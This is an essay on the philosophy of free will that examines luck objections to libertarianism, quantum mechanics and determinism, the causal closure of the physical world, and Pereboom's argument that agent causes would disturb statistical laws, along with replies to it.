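Mele doesn't commit himself to either compatibilism or libertarianism, but he has suggested that a libertarian's best answer to him is to admit that undetermined choices involve some luck and deny that this always rules out responsibility. A four-year-old who decides to snatch his sister's toy may know only dimly that he shouldn't, but he needs only a little control to deserve the little blame we give him. What he does and how he responds to being told off then affect how likely he is to snatch things in future. By the time Alice is an adult, her earlier choices have helped to set her chance of lying to a friend, whereas the machine's operator had no influence on the odds.

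Mele's suggestion has difficulty with the child's very first choice. Nothing the child did earlier set the odds of that choice, so if luck removes control completely, he has no small responsibility to build on. The suggestion is plausible only if luck reduces control without removing it. A critic who thinks the 727th replay is *purely* a matter of chance won't agree that any control remains, while someone who already finds it fair to blame the child slightly probably will.

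### Steward on what has to be open

In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, Steward (2009) thinks that libertarians have defended the wrong possibility. She imagines Joe deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, he hates living alone, her flat is nicer and nearer his work, and moving in would save money. He can think of no reason against it. The libertarian whom Mele attacks has to say that Joe could have decided *against* moving in at that very moment, with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Steward finds it hard to see this as Joe's decision. It would be more like an alien force taking the matter out of his hands, and nobody's freedom could depend on that possibility.

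Steward also rejects van Inwagen's view that people who see no reason to do otherwise are not exercising free will. She calls such views bizarre, since seeing clearly what to do doesn't make anyone less free. In her view, Joe needed only the power to make his decision at that moment or not to make it then. He could have gone on thinking, or put off the decision until he had talked to a friend. If he had not decided then, that would not have been strange, because we don't normally need a special reason for not yet having decided something.

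Steward thinks that every action involves a power of this kind, including those of many animals as they move about. By acting, an agent settles things that were not already settled. In a deterministic world everything is already settled, so there could be no actions and no agents. She calls this view Agency Incompatibilism.

Her distinction removes the absurdity from Joe's case, but it helps less with Alice's. Alice has good reasons both to lie and to tell the truth, and her friend is waiting, so either decision would make sense. Her ability to put off the decision doesn't show whether she controls which one she makes. Steward says it isn't luck that Joe decided when he did, because whether he used his power depended entirely on him. This is much like the agent-causalist's answer, so a critic who rejected that answer will reject this one too. Steward's view also has the startling consequence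 that if physicists discovered that determinism is true, they would thereby have discovered that no dog has ever chased a ball.

### A biological answer

In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the universe is not deterministic and that living things can exert control because the future is open. In a companion paper on the luck objection, *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025), Potter and Mitchell argue that an action can be under-determined, meaning that the facts so far leave more than one possibility open, and still be under the organism's own control. They think the objection relies on assumptions about indeterminacy and decision-making that physics and neuroscience give libertarians good reason to reject.

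*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply from October 2025, praises their account of how evolved creatures cause things but denies that it supports libertarianism. Their account requires organisms to constrain small-scale indeterminism, so the control seems to come from the constraint rather than from the indeterminism. The reply also asks why anyone would want to be able to act against what her character, desires and deliberation determine. A choice is most clearly Alice's when we can trace it to these things, and it seems less hers to the extent that we can't.

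Like Steward, Potter and Mitchell can answer that an organism has something to settle only if physics leaves something open. A compatibilist will reply that an organism can settle what it does even if its own earlier states determine how it settles it. So Potter and Mitchell's account may explain how control and chance can coexist, but it needs an argument like van Inwagen's or Steward's to show that determinism would take control away.

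The philosopher Philip Goff criticises Mitchell from the opposite direction. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, he asks whether it is up to him to water his dragon tree if physics fixes a 90 per cent chance that he will. He thinks fixing the chance constrains him no less than fixing the outcome. If Goff is right, Potter and Mitchell need to say that physics leaves the chances open too.

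### Do compatibilists have the same problem?

Mele's comparison of two worlds requires indeterminism, because deterministic worlds with the same laws and the same past never diverge. But compatibilists needn't believe in determinism, and Alice's choice may be undetermined. If a compatibilist then says that she isn't free, free will depends on physics after all, because it requires determinism, as Hobart believed. If he says that she may still be free, he must answer the luck objection himself, and he can use Franklin's answer. His task is easier than Franklin's, because he needs to show only that indeterminism doesn't undermine Alice's freedom, while a libertarian must also show that she wouldn't be free without it.

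Determinism would still leave Alice subject to constitutive luck, which is luck in the genes and upbringing that made her who she is. Levy, in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, says that determinism doesn't undermine control, but that luck undermines responsibility directly. On his account, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her, she lacks direct control over it and it could easily not have happened. He thinks that constitutive luck and luck in our circumstances together leave nobody responsible for anything. So a person can accept that control is compatible with determinism and still be a sceptic about responsibility.

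Compatibilists can reply, as libertarians did to Galen Strawson, that Alice can be responsible for what she does with her character without having created it. This reply is harder for incompatibilists who require people to be the ultimate sources of their choices, because they have to explain why an unchosen character is compatible with responsibility when it leaves two answers open but not when it settles the answer.

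## Physics and the causal closure of the physical world

We might learn from physics whether determinism is true and whether physical events have only physical causes. Philosophers call the second thesis the causal closure of the physical world. Alice's lips are physical objects, and so are the neurons that make them move. If earlier physical events account for everything those neurons do, it is hard to see what Alice herself could add.

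The worry about causal closure doesn't depend on determinism. The physical world could be closed but indeterministic, if earlier physical events gave a neuron a 30 per cent chance of firing and nothing non-physical ever interfered. It could also be deterministic but not closed, if immaterial souls moved bodies according to strict laws of their own.

### Does quantum mechanics refute determinism?

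In quantum mechanics, the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only the probability that it will decay in the next hour. Many physicists have concluded that determinism is false. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* entry, thinks this conclusion is hasty, because whether it follows depends on how one interprets the theory.

The Schrödinger equation, the central law of quantum mechanics, is normally taken to be deterministic. It describes how a system's wavefunction, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate probabilities, changes over time. For an atom that can decay, the equation leads to a wavefunction that includes both the decayed and the intact state, but an observer finds only one of them.

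Physicists long said that the wavefunction "collapses" to a single result when someone makes a measurement, but nobody could define a measurement in physical terms. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that collapses happen at random, without any measurement. A single particle would collapse on average only once in hundreds of millions of years, but a measuring device has so many particles that one collapses almost at once and makes the others collapse too. If they are right, determinism is false, because nothing determines when a collapse happens or exactly where it leaves the particle. *Notes to Causal Determinism* (Hoefer 2023) concludes that such a theory solves some problems of interpretation but leaves others.

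David Bohm showed in 1952 that a deterministic theory can account for quantum phenomena. In his theory, every particle always has a definite position, and the wavefunction guides it along a definite path. An atom decays when it does because of where its particles started, which nobody can find out precisely enough to predict the decay. If the starting positions have the right statistical spread, Bohm's theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Its weakness is that physicists have not extended it to everything the Standard Model of particle physics covers, and one extension, by John Bell, is indeterministic.

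The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic. It has no collapses, and every result in the wavefunction occurs in some branch of reality. If the wavefunction contains both of Alice's possible answers, she lies in one branch and tells the truth in another. The physicist Nicolas Gisin objects that this leaves no room for free will. Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, argues that it allows even something much like Chisholm's version of free will, but adds that he doesn't know whether physics can prove any position on the question.

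Observing how things behave may not settle whether the world is deterministic either. Suppose a ball rolls without friction on a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Its path is deterministic, but a tiny change in its starting direction soon produces a completely different path. If we record every 30 seconds only which quarter of the table the ball is in, the results look random. Patrick Suppes concluded from mathematical results of this kind that neither determinists nor their opponents need fear refutation by experiment. Hoefer is more cautious, because anyone who recorded the ball's position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second would soon see the pattern.

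### What hard determinists can claim

Hard determinists can't cite physics as proof of determinism, but they can say it is a serious possibility, because Bohm's theory and the many-worlds interpretation are both deterministic. Quantum mechanics doesn't help libertarians much by itself either. They need indeterminism at or near the moment of choice, and an atom decaying at random in a rock doesn't provide it.

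A hard determinist can also retreat to near determinism. A computer starts up the same way each morning, and physicists who believe in quantum chance agree that it usually averages out in objects of that size. But a Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click, and only neuroscientists can tell us whether brains are more like computers or Geiger counters. Sceptics about free will don't have to wait for the answer, because they can adopt Pereboom's position, which doesn't require determinism.

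Physics may also weaken the step from determinism to unfreedom. In the deterministic theories that physicists know, the state of the world today and the laws together fix the past just as they fix the future. Hoefer, Jenann Ismael and Barry Loewer have argued from this that the past has no special power to constrain us, so determinism and freedom are compatible. An incompatibilist can reasonably answer that the Consequence Argument's premise about the past never came from physics, since nobody can do anything about the last ice age, whatever the equations are like. But then even a proof of determinism would not make hard determinism a result of physics.

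### The exclusion argument

Closure comes in two main versions. In the deterministic version, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning a set of physical events that together guarantee it. The words "that has a cause" allow for events like the Big Bang, which may have had no cause. In the probabilistic version, which David Papineau introduced to allow for quantum mechanics, earlier physical events completely fix the chance of every physical event.

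Jaegwon Kim used closure to argue that mental events can't cause anything physical unless they are physical events themselves. The same reasoning, known as the exclusion argument, applies to Alice:

1. If Alice is the agent cause of her lie, she causes some event in her brain, and her causing it does not consist in physical events causing it.
2. That brain event has a cause, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause.
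3. Events that have a sufficient physical cause don't regularly have a separate cause as well.
4. So Alice is not the agent cause of her lie.

Step 3 allows for exceptions. If two assassins fire independently and both bullets strike at the same moment, the victim's death has two sufficient causes. But it would be very surprising if every free action were like that, with Alice and her neurons each a sufficient cause. Markosian, who thinks that an agent can cause what earlier events also made inevitable, seems committed to something like this.

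Libertarians respond to the argument in different ways. Clarke thinks that Alice and her reasons cause the decision together and that neither is enough alone, so he has to reject step 2. A non-causal libertarian may say that the event has no cause, in which case the deterministic version of closure doesn't apply to it. Event-causal libertarians can accept the probabilistic version, because they can say that Alice's having her reasons is itself a physical event. The exclusion argument is therefore a special problem for those who think Alice is a cause over and above the events in her.

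### The argument without determinism

Suppose that physical events don't guarantee Alice's lie but give the crucial brain event a 30 per cent chance. If Alice can raise that chance to 50 per cent, the physical facts did not fix it, and the probabilistic version of closure is false. Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, accept that a libertarian choice would change the probabilities in this way. They conclude that free will is no easier to reconcile with quantum chance than with deterministic physics, and that the brain may not obey standard physics.

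If Alice leaves the chance at 30 per cent, closure is true, but her being an agent cause makes no difference to how likely the event is. A defender of the exclusion argument can then extend step 3 to say that when physical causes completely fix an event's chance, we have no reason to add another cause.

This extension is weaker than the original. Unlike a sufficient cause, a 30 per cent chance leaves open whether the event will happen, and an agent-causalist can say that Alice settles that. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) criticizes Papineau for treating the change from sufficient causes to chances as an unimportant complication, although a probabilistic theory doesn't exclude non-physical causes behind the individual results. According to a sequel, *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), anyone who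 calls the results merely random has already assumed that only the physical world exists.

The objection is logically sound. But if an agent never changes the chances, no single case can reveal her influence, so physics can't provide evidence for her either. Over many cases, her choices would also have to match those chances, which may require an incredible coincidence.

### The evidence for closure

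Physics textbooks do not list closure as a law, so people who believe it need an argument. The oldest argument appeals to conservation laws. The total energy of a closed system never changes, and when a cue ball sets another ball rolling, it loses the energy that the other gains. An immaterial mind has no mass, charge or speed, and so apparently no energy to give. If it moved a neuron, the neuron would gain energy that nothing else had lost.

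Justin Tiehen traces the history of this argument in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*. Leibniz used the conservation of momentum against Descartes, who believed that the soul moves the body. Hermann von Helmholtz, who published a famous paper on the conservation of energy in 1847, opposed biologists who believed in a special life force. If a life force could switch off a stone's weight, lift the stone without using energy and switch the weight back on, the falling stone could drive a perpetual motion machine. David Lewis held that if something non-physical changed the motion of particles, physics would be wrong, not merely incomplete.

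Papineau realised that conservation of energy isn't enough to establish causal closure. The law requires the total to stay the same, but it doesn't specify what kinds of energy there are. W. D. Hart suggested that there might be psychic energy, which converts into the ordinary kinds. If so, Alice's mind could move her neurons without violating the law.

Papineau therefore added two pieces of evidence, which Sophie Gibb sets out in *Physical Determinability*. Forces that once seemed special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces, so a special mental force is unlikely. If one existed, physiologists should have noticed its effects in the body, but detailed research has revealed none. Papineau concludes that over a century of research has fully established closure.

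The causal closure of the physical world is a fairly recent discovery, not an old dogma. According to Papineau in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seventeenth-century physicists recognised very few kinds of cause, Newton's early followers recognised almost any, and the discovery of energy conservation narrowed the range again. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* notes that his history is quick and in places openly speculative.

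Gibb accepts Papineau's evidence for the sake of argument but denies that closure follows from it. Even if there is no mental energy, a mind might redistribute the energy already in the brain without adding any. C. D. Broad suggested something like this. A mind might also affect what happens without changing or redistributing energy at all. Papineau needs to rule out both possibilities, and conservation laws do not do so.

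The physiological evidence is strong against any mental force powerful enough to move limbs. It is weaker against a slight influence on a few neurons at the moment of choice, because nobody has measured everything in a working brain and compared it with what physical laws predict. Closure is a well-supported generalisation from systems that physicists can isolate, but nobody has tested it directly in the brain during a choice, where libertarians most need it to fail.

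### Laws of nature and "nothing else is acting"

*Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action* (Herzberg and von Wachter, 2019), a collection of papers, includes a dispute over how far closure rests on the laws of physics. Von Wachter presents believers in closure with a dilemma. If closure means only that no physical event happens to have a non-physical cause, he thinks we can know it only after rejecting the evidence for souls, God and agent causes, so it can't be a reason for rejecting them. If closure means that earlier physical events must necessitate every physical event, he argues that it is false, because any process, even a tidal wave, can be stopped, and so no event necessitates a later one.

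Michael Esfeld replies that closure is indeed a claim about the actual world, and that the success of physics is the reason to believe it. The equations of physics relate the motion of everything in the universe to four kinds of interaction: gravity, electromagnetism, and the weak and strong nuclear forces. They contain no clause allowing something outside the physical world to intervene. Esfeld says that anyone who takes these equations to be true is committed to closure, whether the laws are deterministic or probabilistic.

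Von Wachter answers that the laws are different from the equations of motion. The law of gravitation gives the gravitational force between two bodies, whatever other forces are acting on them. To calculate how the bodies will move, we also have to assume that nothing else is acting on them. Kepler's ellipses, for instance, follow from the law only if we ignore everything except the sun and one planet. Carl Hempel noted that calculations like this assume the absence of friction, magnetism and, strictly speaking, "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". An equation for the whole universe would need the same assumption, which the experiments that confirm the law don't test.

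Tiehen supports von Wachter's conclusion with an example. An enemy plane is about to shoot down a bomber, but a fighter shoots down the enemy, and the bomber destroys its target. The destruction depended on the fighter, even though it never touched the target. Similarly, one immaterial thing might stop another from interfering with a billiard ball. The ball would roll exactly as it should under the laws of physics, but one cause of its reaching the pocket would be non-physical. Nobody believes this happens, but because it is possible, the truths of physics don't entail closure.

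Some philosophers object that the principle doesn't belong to physics. According to *Causal Stance* (2026), the laws relate physical states at different times, and these relations are not causal if a cause is something we could intervene on to change its effect. "Physical causal closure" is then undefined within physics. But a critic of agent causation can avoid the word "cause" by saying that earlier physical states and the laws fix the chances of all later physical states. That claim would be false if Alice changed the chances of what her neurons do.

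Von Wachter is right that closure is not a law and that no set of laws entails it. But the assumption that nothing else is acting has worked wherever physicists have been able to check it. He has to say that it fails in the brains of people making choices, and there is no independent sign of this in physics. He holds that the case must rest on other evidence, such as our experience of acting. Ansgar Beckermann, in Herzberg and von Wachter's collection, disputes that evidence and objects both to arguments for dualism from introspection and to agent causation itself. If his objections succeed, doubts about closure give us no reason to believe in agent causes.

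Esfeld doesn't think that closure threatens free will, because he is sympathetic to the view that laws merely summarise how matter moves throughout history. On that view, if people had chosen differently, the laws would have been slightly different. This is close to Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument, and it requires no change to physics. But an incompatibilist who thinks that the laws limit what we can do will not accept that this is freedom.

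Richard Swinburne argues, in the same collection, that hardly anyone could be justified in believing closure. To know that a theory made successful predictions, a scientist must know that someone did the calculations, which usually means trusting memory or testimony. Swinburne thinks we can trust them only if the conscious experience of calculating caused the brain event behind the memory or report. If closure is true and conscious experiences are not physical, they cause nothing in the brain, which is a serious problem for anyone who believes both. But a physicalist, who thinks the experience of calculating *is* a brain event, can accept closure and still trust his memory.

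### Minds that work through physical causes

Several philosophers hope to preserve most of causal closure by saying that the mind or agent emerges from the brain and acts through it. Agent-causalists need Alice to have powers that don't derive from the powers of her parts, so we have to ask whether she changes what the particles in her brain would otherwise do.

E. J. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000), argues that a non-physical decision could have physical effects without violating closure. He thinks that critics of dualism have not found a closure principle strong enough to refute it without begging the question. The principle that no physical event has a non-physical cause simply denies what the dualist believes. The deterministic version of closure is more reasonable, but it is too weak. Suppose earlier brain events cause Alice to make a non-physical decision,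 which helps to cause her lips to move. The brain events are a sufficient cause of the movement because they produce it by way of the decision. Closure holds and the movement is not caused twice over, yet a non-physical decision has helped to cause it.

A physicalist could insist that an event must have a sufficient physical cause at every moment at which it has any cause. Lowe thinks this stronger principle goes beyond the evidence. Suppose physiologists find a sufficient physical cause 100 milliseconds before a movement, and there is reason to think that a mental event 90 milliseconds before the movement played a part. The physicalist must then assume that there was another sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and one at every moment in between, before anyone has looked for them.

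Lowe also suggests what the mental event might do. When we trace the causes of a bodily movement back into the brain, we find many separate chains of neural events that come together. Lowe compares their convergence to the death of a man who walks past a house just as a slate falls from the roof. If the wind dislodged the slate, his death was a coincidence, but not if a jealous neighbour rigged a tripwire to bring it down. Alice's decision may be like the tripwire, linking chains that would otherwise seem to meet by chance. A scientist could then identify every physical cause of the movement and still miss why they came together.

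Lowe's example shows how a non-physical mind could affect events in a causally closed world, but it doesn't give Alice libertarian freedom, because earlier physical events are sufficient for her decision, and so for her lie. If we change the example so that nothing determines her decision, the neural events her decision helps to cause no longer have a sufficient physical cause, and the deterministic version of closure is false.

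The probabilistic version of causal closure is easier to satisfy. Earlier brain events could give Alice's decision to lie a 30 per cent chance, and so fix the chances of everything she does as a result. O'Connor's emergent agent is compatible with this if, as Morales thinks, the agent's choices follow the probabilities that physics gives. But then Alice, as something over and above the physical facts, has no influence on how likely she is to lie.

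Gibb has a different model, in which mental events resemble the fighter plane in the warplane story. Alice's decision stops something from preventing her lips from moving, but physical causes produce the movement itself. This avoids any transfer of energy. But if the thing that would have prevented the movement is in her brain, the decision still makes a difference to it, and a believer in closure will ask why that isn't a physical effect. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, Goff suggests a more radical way of removing the conflict, on which particles are agent causes too. He argues that this is consistent with observation and has advantages for anyone who already believes in agent causation in people, but the obvious disadvantage is that it also requires believing in agent causation in electrons.

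### Causes at the level of the person

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, accept that Alice's actions have sufficient physical causes but reject step 3 of the exclusion argument. They think a cause must make a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect would happen if the cause did and would not happen otherwise.

Their example is a sealed flask that breaks when the water in it boils. The exact motion of the molecules was sufficient to break it. But if the molecules had moved slightly differently and the water had still boiled, the flask would still have broken. If the water had not boiled, the flask would have survived. So the boiling, rather than the exact motion of the molecules, made the difference to whether the flask broke.

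List and Menzies think the same is true of intentions and brain states. If Alice's neurons had been in a slightly different state in which she still intended to lie, she would still have lied. If she hadn't intended to lie, she wouldn't have. So her intention caused the lie, even though the exact state of her neurons was sufficient for it, because a state can be sufficient for an effect without making the difference to whether it happens. List and Menzies add that in such cases the intention excludes the exact brain state from being the cause, which reverses Kim's argument.

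List and Menzies's reply depends on their account of causation. Kim thinks a cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball pushes another, and on that view the brain state still seems to produce the action by itself. List and Menzies answer that scientists discover causes through controlled experiments, which reveal what makes a difference and not some further "oomph". This is a good defence of the everyday belief that people act because of what they think and want.

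List and Menzies's argument is much less useful to an agent-causalist. They set agent causation aside as "metaphysically mysterious" and defend causation by Alice's mental states instead. Their test can't identify Alice herself as the cause of her lie rather than the other possible answer, because without her neither answer would be given. Their argument also works if determinism is true, in which case events before her birth were sufficient for both her intention and her lie.

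In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List tries to add the ability to do otherwise. He argues that free will is a real feature of people at a higher level than particles, and that it doesn't conflict with deterministic fundamental laws. A complete psychological description of Alice fits many arrangements of the particles in and around her. Some lead her to lie and others to tell the truth, so both are possible given her psychology. List argues that this isn't just a matter of our ignorance, because we can't explain human action without treating people as choosing between real options.

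List has called the result "compatibilist libertarianism", but on the usual definition it is compatibilism. An incompatibilist will say that Alice's particles were in only one of those arrangements, which allowed only one answer. This objection fails if he is right that psychology is the level that matters for freedom. But a libertarian who thinks Alice could have told the truth with every particle in the same place also needs a gap in the physics.

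## Whether free agents would disturb statistical laws

If the laws of physics give the brain event behind Alice's lie a 32 per cent chance, she could settle whether it happens without breaking any law. Pereboom thinks a conflict with the laws appears only when we count thousands of choices.

Pereboom's scepticism about free will depends on this problem. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he rejects agent causation because nobody can reconcile it with our best physical theories.

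### The wild coincidences objection

Pereboom begins with deterministic laws. Suppose they fix which neurons will fire when Alice answers her friend, while nothing determines what she decides. Sooner or later she should decide on something that the laws don't predict, because matching their predictions every time would take extraordinary luck. If she had a 95 per cent chance of matching the prediction on each occasion, she would match all 100 predictions in a run of 100 choices about once in 170 attempts, and all 1,000 in a run of 1,000 practically never.

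He then argues that statistical laws don't help. Runyan quotes a 2013 version of this argument in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*. It concerns all the possible actions with a physical component, such as a brain event, that has a chance of about 0.32 of occurring. A frequency far from 32 per cent would not strictly contradict the law, but over a large number of occasions we should expect a frequency very close to 32 per cent.

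How closely the observed frequency should match the law depends on the number of occasions. If the law gives an event a probability of 0.32, it predicts about 3,200 occurrences in 10,000 occasions. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the total, is √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47, so the total should fall between 3,109 and 3,291 about 19 times out of 20. If free agents settled whether these events happened and chose them 35 per cent of the time, the total would be about 3,500, more than six standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce a total that high in only about one in ten billion such series.

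| Occasions | Occurrences predicted | Standard deviation | Total if agents choose 35 per cent | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 4.7 | 35 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 320 | 14.8 | 350 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 47 | 3,500 | 6.4 |

The difference would go unnoticed after 100 choices but be obvious after 10,000. Smaller differences take more choices to detect. If agents chose the action 32.1 per cent of the time instead of 32 per cent, the excess would reach three standard deviations after about two million choices.

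Pereboom argues that nothing would keep free agents choosing the action 32 per cent of the time. An agent cause is distinct from the reasons and brain states that incline her, since she can act against them. Even if they incline her strongly towards the action, she can refrain at every opportunity. If she still chose it about 3,200 times in 10,000, we would have "a match of frequencies without an explanation".

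An agent-causalist might say that an agent's reasons explain the match, because people mostly do what they have more reason to do. That would explain a rough match, but the frequency has to stay within about one percentage point of the prediction over 10,000 occasions and a tenth of a point over a million, and the same must be true of actions with every other chance. It is hard to see how reasons that merely incline an agent could keep her so close to the frequency that physics predicts.

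Pereboom therefore offers the agent-causalist two options. On "reconciliation", free choices conform to the physical laws, but he finds this conformity not credible. On "overriding", free choices depart from those laws. He thinks overriding is the better option, but that we have no evidence of such departures.

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, reach a similar view as physicists. They argue that the law of large numbers puts "probability pressure" on an agent not to choose unusual sequences, so libertarian choices would deviate from the probabilities of physics.

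### Why nobody has found a departure

Physicists and physiologists have not reported any such departure, but they also have not run the test that Pereboom's example describes. They would need to calculate from physics the chance of some brain event just before a choice, find thousands of occasions with that chance, and count how often the event happened. The calculation would require a far more detailed description of living brain tissue than anyone can obtain.

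Physicists can measure a radioactive atom's chance of decaying by watching many atoms of the same kind. Researchers can't measure the chance of a choice this way, because no two brains are in the same state and no brain returns to exactly the same state. They could estimate the chance of lying from how often people lie, but then the choices would match the estimate automatically, whether or not agents had influenced them.

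Steady frequencies in behaviour wouldn't reveal the physical chances either. In *Laws Loosened*, Steward (2022) points out that Mendel's laws of inheritance give fixed chances, such as one in four, even though the underlying mechanisms may be deterministic. A psychologist who found that 32 per cent of people lie in Alice's situation would likewise learn nothing about what physics allows in any one case.

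Nayakar and Srikanth add that an experimenter would have to isolate the brain from outside influences, because otherwise ordinary noise could explain any odd result. They conclude that free will is "experimentally inaccessible". This conclusion fits badly with their claim that free will causes deviations from the probability rule, since experiments can in principle detect deviations from a known rule. The difficulty they describe seems to be practical.

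So the absence of any known departure from statistical laws is weak evidence that agents don't override them. The success of physics in much simpler systems is better evidence for Pereboom's view, as it is for causal closure.

### Runyan's reply: the chances move

Runyan thinks there is a credible explanation for why free agents would always conform to statistical laws. He imagines a student, Ellie, who starts with a 0.32 chance of raising her hand each time she could answer a question in class. He uses a chi-square test, a standard way of checking whether a count fits a prediction. Ellie can raise her hand 25 to 39 times over 100 occasions and still fit the prediction, and zero to three times over the first five.

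But what Ellie does may change her chances. If she raises her hand on the first occasion, her chance on the second might jump to 0.65, and then to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.87 as she keeps doing it. If so, she can raise her hand all five times and still fit the prediction, because her average chance is about 0.66. Five in a row would happen about once in ten series with these rising chances, compared with about once in 300 with a constant chance of 0.32.

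Ellie's motivation may also limit what she does. If she raises her hand on the first three occasions, she may not want to raise it on the next two. Runyan thinks that these limits, together with her influence on her later chances, explain why she always meets expectations even though she settles what she does each time.

Runyan cites evidence that chances do change in this way. When experimenters repeatedly ask people to move either their left or right hand, the choice on one trial affects the probability of the same choice on the next. More generally, nervous systems learn by changing the connections between neurons, sometimes very quickly. Runyan argues that Pereboom needs chances that *can't* change as a result of what the agent does, and has no evidence that any exist. He adds that it is hard to see how there could be such evidence, because we couldn't distinguish a chance that can't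 change from one that can but never does.

The evidence is good, but Pereboom can accept all of it, because chances can change while the law stays the same. If the law assigns a 0.32 chance to any brain in a certain state, it assigns a different chance once Ellie's growing confidence has put her brain in a different state. Pereboom's example can also include every occasion on which the chance just before the choice was 0.32, whoever was choosing and whatever the action was.

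The chances could even differ between occasions. The sum of the chances just before each of 10,000 choices is the number of occurrences to expect. However the chances vary, the standard deviation of the difference between the actual total and this sum is at most 50. So an agent who chose independently of these chances would be as conspicuous as before.

Runyan's point about motivation explains some conformity. But if Ellie has so little motivation that she won't raise her hand, her lack of motivation makes her conform, and she isn't settling anything at that moment. Runyan accepts that her earlier actions have already settled the matter on some of these occasions. Pereboom is asking about the remaining occasions, when she could still raise her hand or not.

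### Baker's reply: agents are already in the laws

Jordan Baker's reply uses Clarke's account, on which it is a law of nature that Alice and her reasons cause her decision together. As Runyan summarises this "integrated" approach, the chance that the physical component of an action will occur is also the chance that the agent will settle the matter that way. If the event behind Alice's lie has a 0.32 chance of occurring, there is a 0.32 chance that she and her reasons will jointly cause it. Her choices therefore have no second, independent source that would have to match the law.

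This removes the coincidence as Pereboom states it, but it raises a question about the laws. Physicists worked out the rules for quantum chances mostly by studying systems without free agents, such as atoms and light. If the same rules give the right figures for Alice's brain, why does a law that includes agents give exactly the same chances as a law that doesn't? Baker could say that this is just how nature is. That would be an improvement, because it would leave one unexplained fact about the laws instead of countless unexplained matches between choices and chances.

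Baker could instead say that the chances are different where agents are involved. Then the match would no longer need explaining, but the laws of physics as we know them would be wrong about brains, and he would have adopted a form of overriding. If he keeps the usual chances, a critic can answer that the ordinary equations, which don't mention agents, already account for the frequencies.

Critics can also object, as in the rollback debate, that the integrated agent lacks the ability to do otherwise because she can't depart much from an overall pattern. Baker can answer that nobody needs the power to produce a particular total, since each person is responsible only for her own choices.

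### Taggart's reply: where the improbability comes from

Christopher Taggart grants Pereboom's assumptions that free agents act independently of the physical laws and could depart from them. He asks what entitles Pereboom to say that their never departing is improbable. Let L be the claim that all events follow physical laws with fixed long-run frequencies, and A the claim that agent-causal libertarianism is true. Pereboom needs the probability of A given L to be close to zero, and

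P(A | L) = P(A and L) / P(L).

So P(A and L) must be very small. Evidence for L can't establish this, because it doesn't show how likely A and L are to be true together. Pereboom therefore needs a reason to think the probability is small that doesn't depend on that evidence.

The first of the two candidates Taggart considers is that free agents seem to have many more ways to depart from the laws than to conform to them. But both collections of possible worlds are infinite, and Taggart says we have no reliable sense of their relative sizes. Someone could just as easily feel that there are more ways to conform. He also doubts that the combination of A and L has any definite probability.

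The second candidate is simplicity, since an explanation of the frequencies is simpler if it doesn't mention free agents. Taggart replies that leaving agents out of an explanation is different from denying that they exist. If we had independent reasons to believe in them, the fact that physicists don't need them would not refute those reasons.

Taggart is right that Pereboom gives no method for assigning the probability. But we can estimate how likely a match is without measuring collections of worlds. Suppose we have no idea how often independent agents would choose an action whose physical chance is 0.32, so we treat every rate from never to always as equally likely. Their rate over 10,000 occasions then has about a 3 per cent chance of falling within three standard deviations of the prediction, compared with over 99 per cent if physical chances alone produce the total. A match would therefore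 favour physics alone by about 35 to 1. Further matches for actions with other chances would strengthen this evidence if the agents' rates for different actions are unconnected.

Treating all rates as equally likely is arbitrary, as Taggart could object. But the match is likely only if we already expect agents to choose the action close to 32 per cent of the time, and a reason to expect that is the explanation Pereboom says is missing. If we didn't require such a reason, we couldn't even rule out a spirit who freely chooses every roulette number and happens to match the odds of the wheel.

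Someone who starts out nearly certain that people are agent causes could remain confident after one match, so the calculation does not show that agent causes are improbable overall. It also assumes that the match exists, and nobody has yet counted choices and compared the results with the physical chances.

### Müller's reply: only deterministic laws create the problem

Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, argues that Pereboom's conclusion is valid for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. Under deterministic laws, the physical past already settles what Alice's neurons will do. If Alice also settles it independently, the two must agree every time. Under statistical laws, the past doesn't settle which event happens, so there is no already settled outcome that her choice has to match.

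The only remaining requirement is that the frequency of Alice's choices match the chance. If 0.32 is the chance *that Alice will cause the event*, the match needs no special explanation, because things with a 32 per cent chance usually happen about 32 per cent of the time. This fits well with O'Connor's view that an agent has a propensity of a certain strength to cause each intention.

Pereboom can ask why the chance that Alice will cause the event should equal the chance physicists would calculate from her neurons alone. If her propensity is the same thing as the physical chance, the two must match, but then her power to act against her inclinations is only the power to do the less likely thing about as often as physics predicts. If her propensity is a separate feature of her, the match is a coincidence. Müller's distinction is therefore a good answer for agent-causalists who identify the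 propensity with the physical chance, but it doesn't help those who think of the agent, as Pereboom does, as a cause independent of everything that inclines her.

### Choices with no chance at all

Steward's work suggests a possibility that Pereboom leaves out. She notes that statistical and deterministic laws both fix the chances of events, though deterministic laws fix them only at zero or one. But there might be events whose chances no law fixes. She imagines a world whose only law is that red things turn blue after ten seconds and red again after another ten, while everything else is chaos. If free choices were lawless in this way, no law would set a 0.32 chance for Alice's choices to match or depart from.

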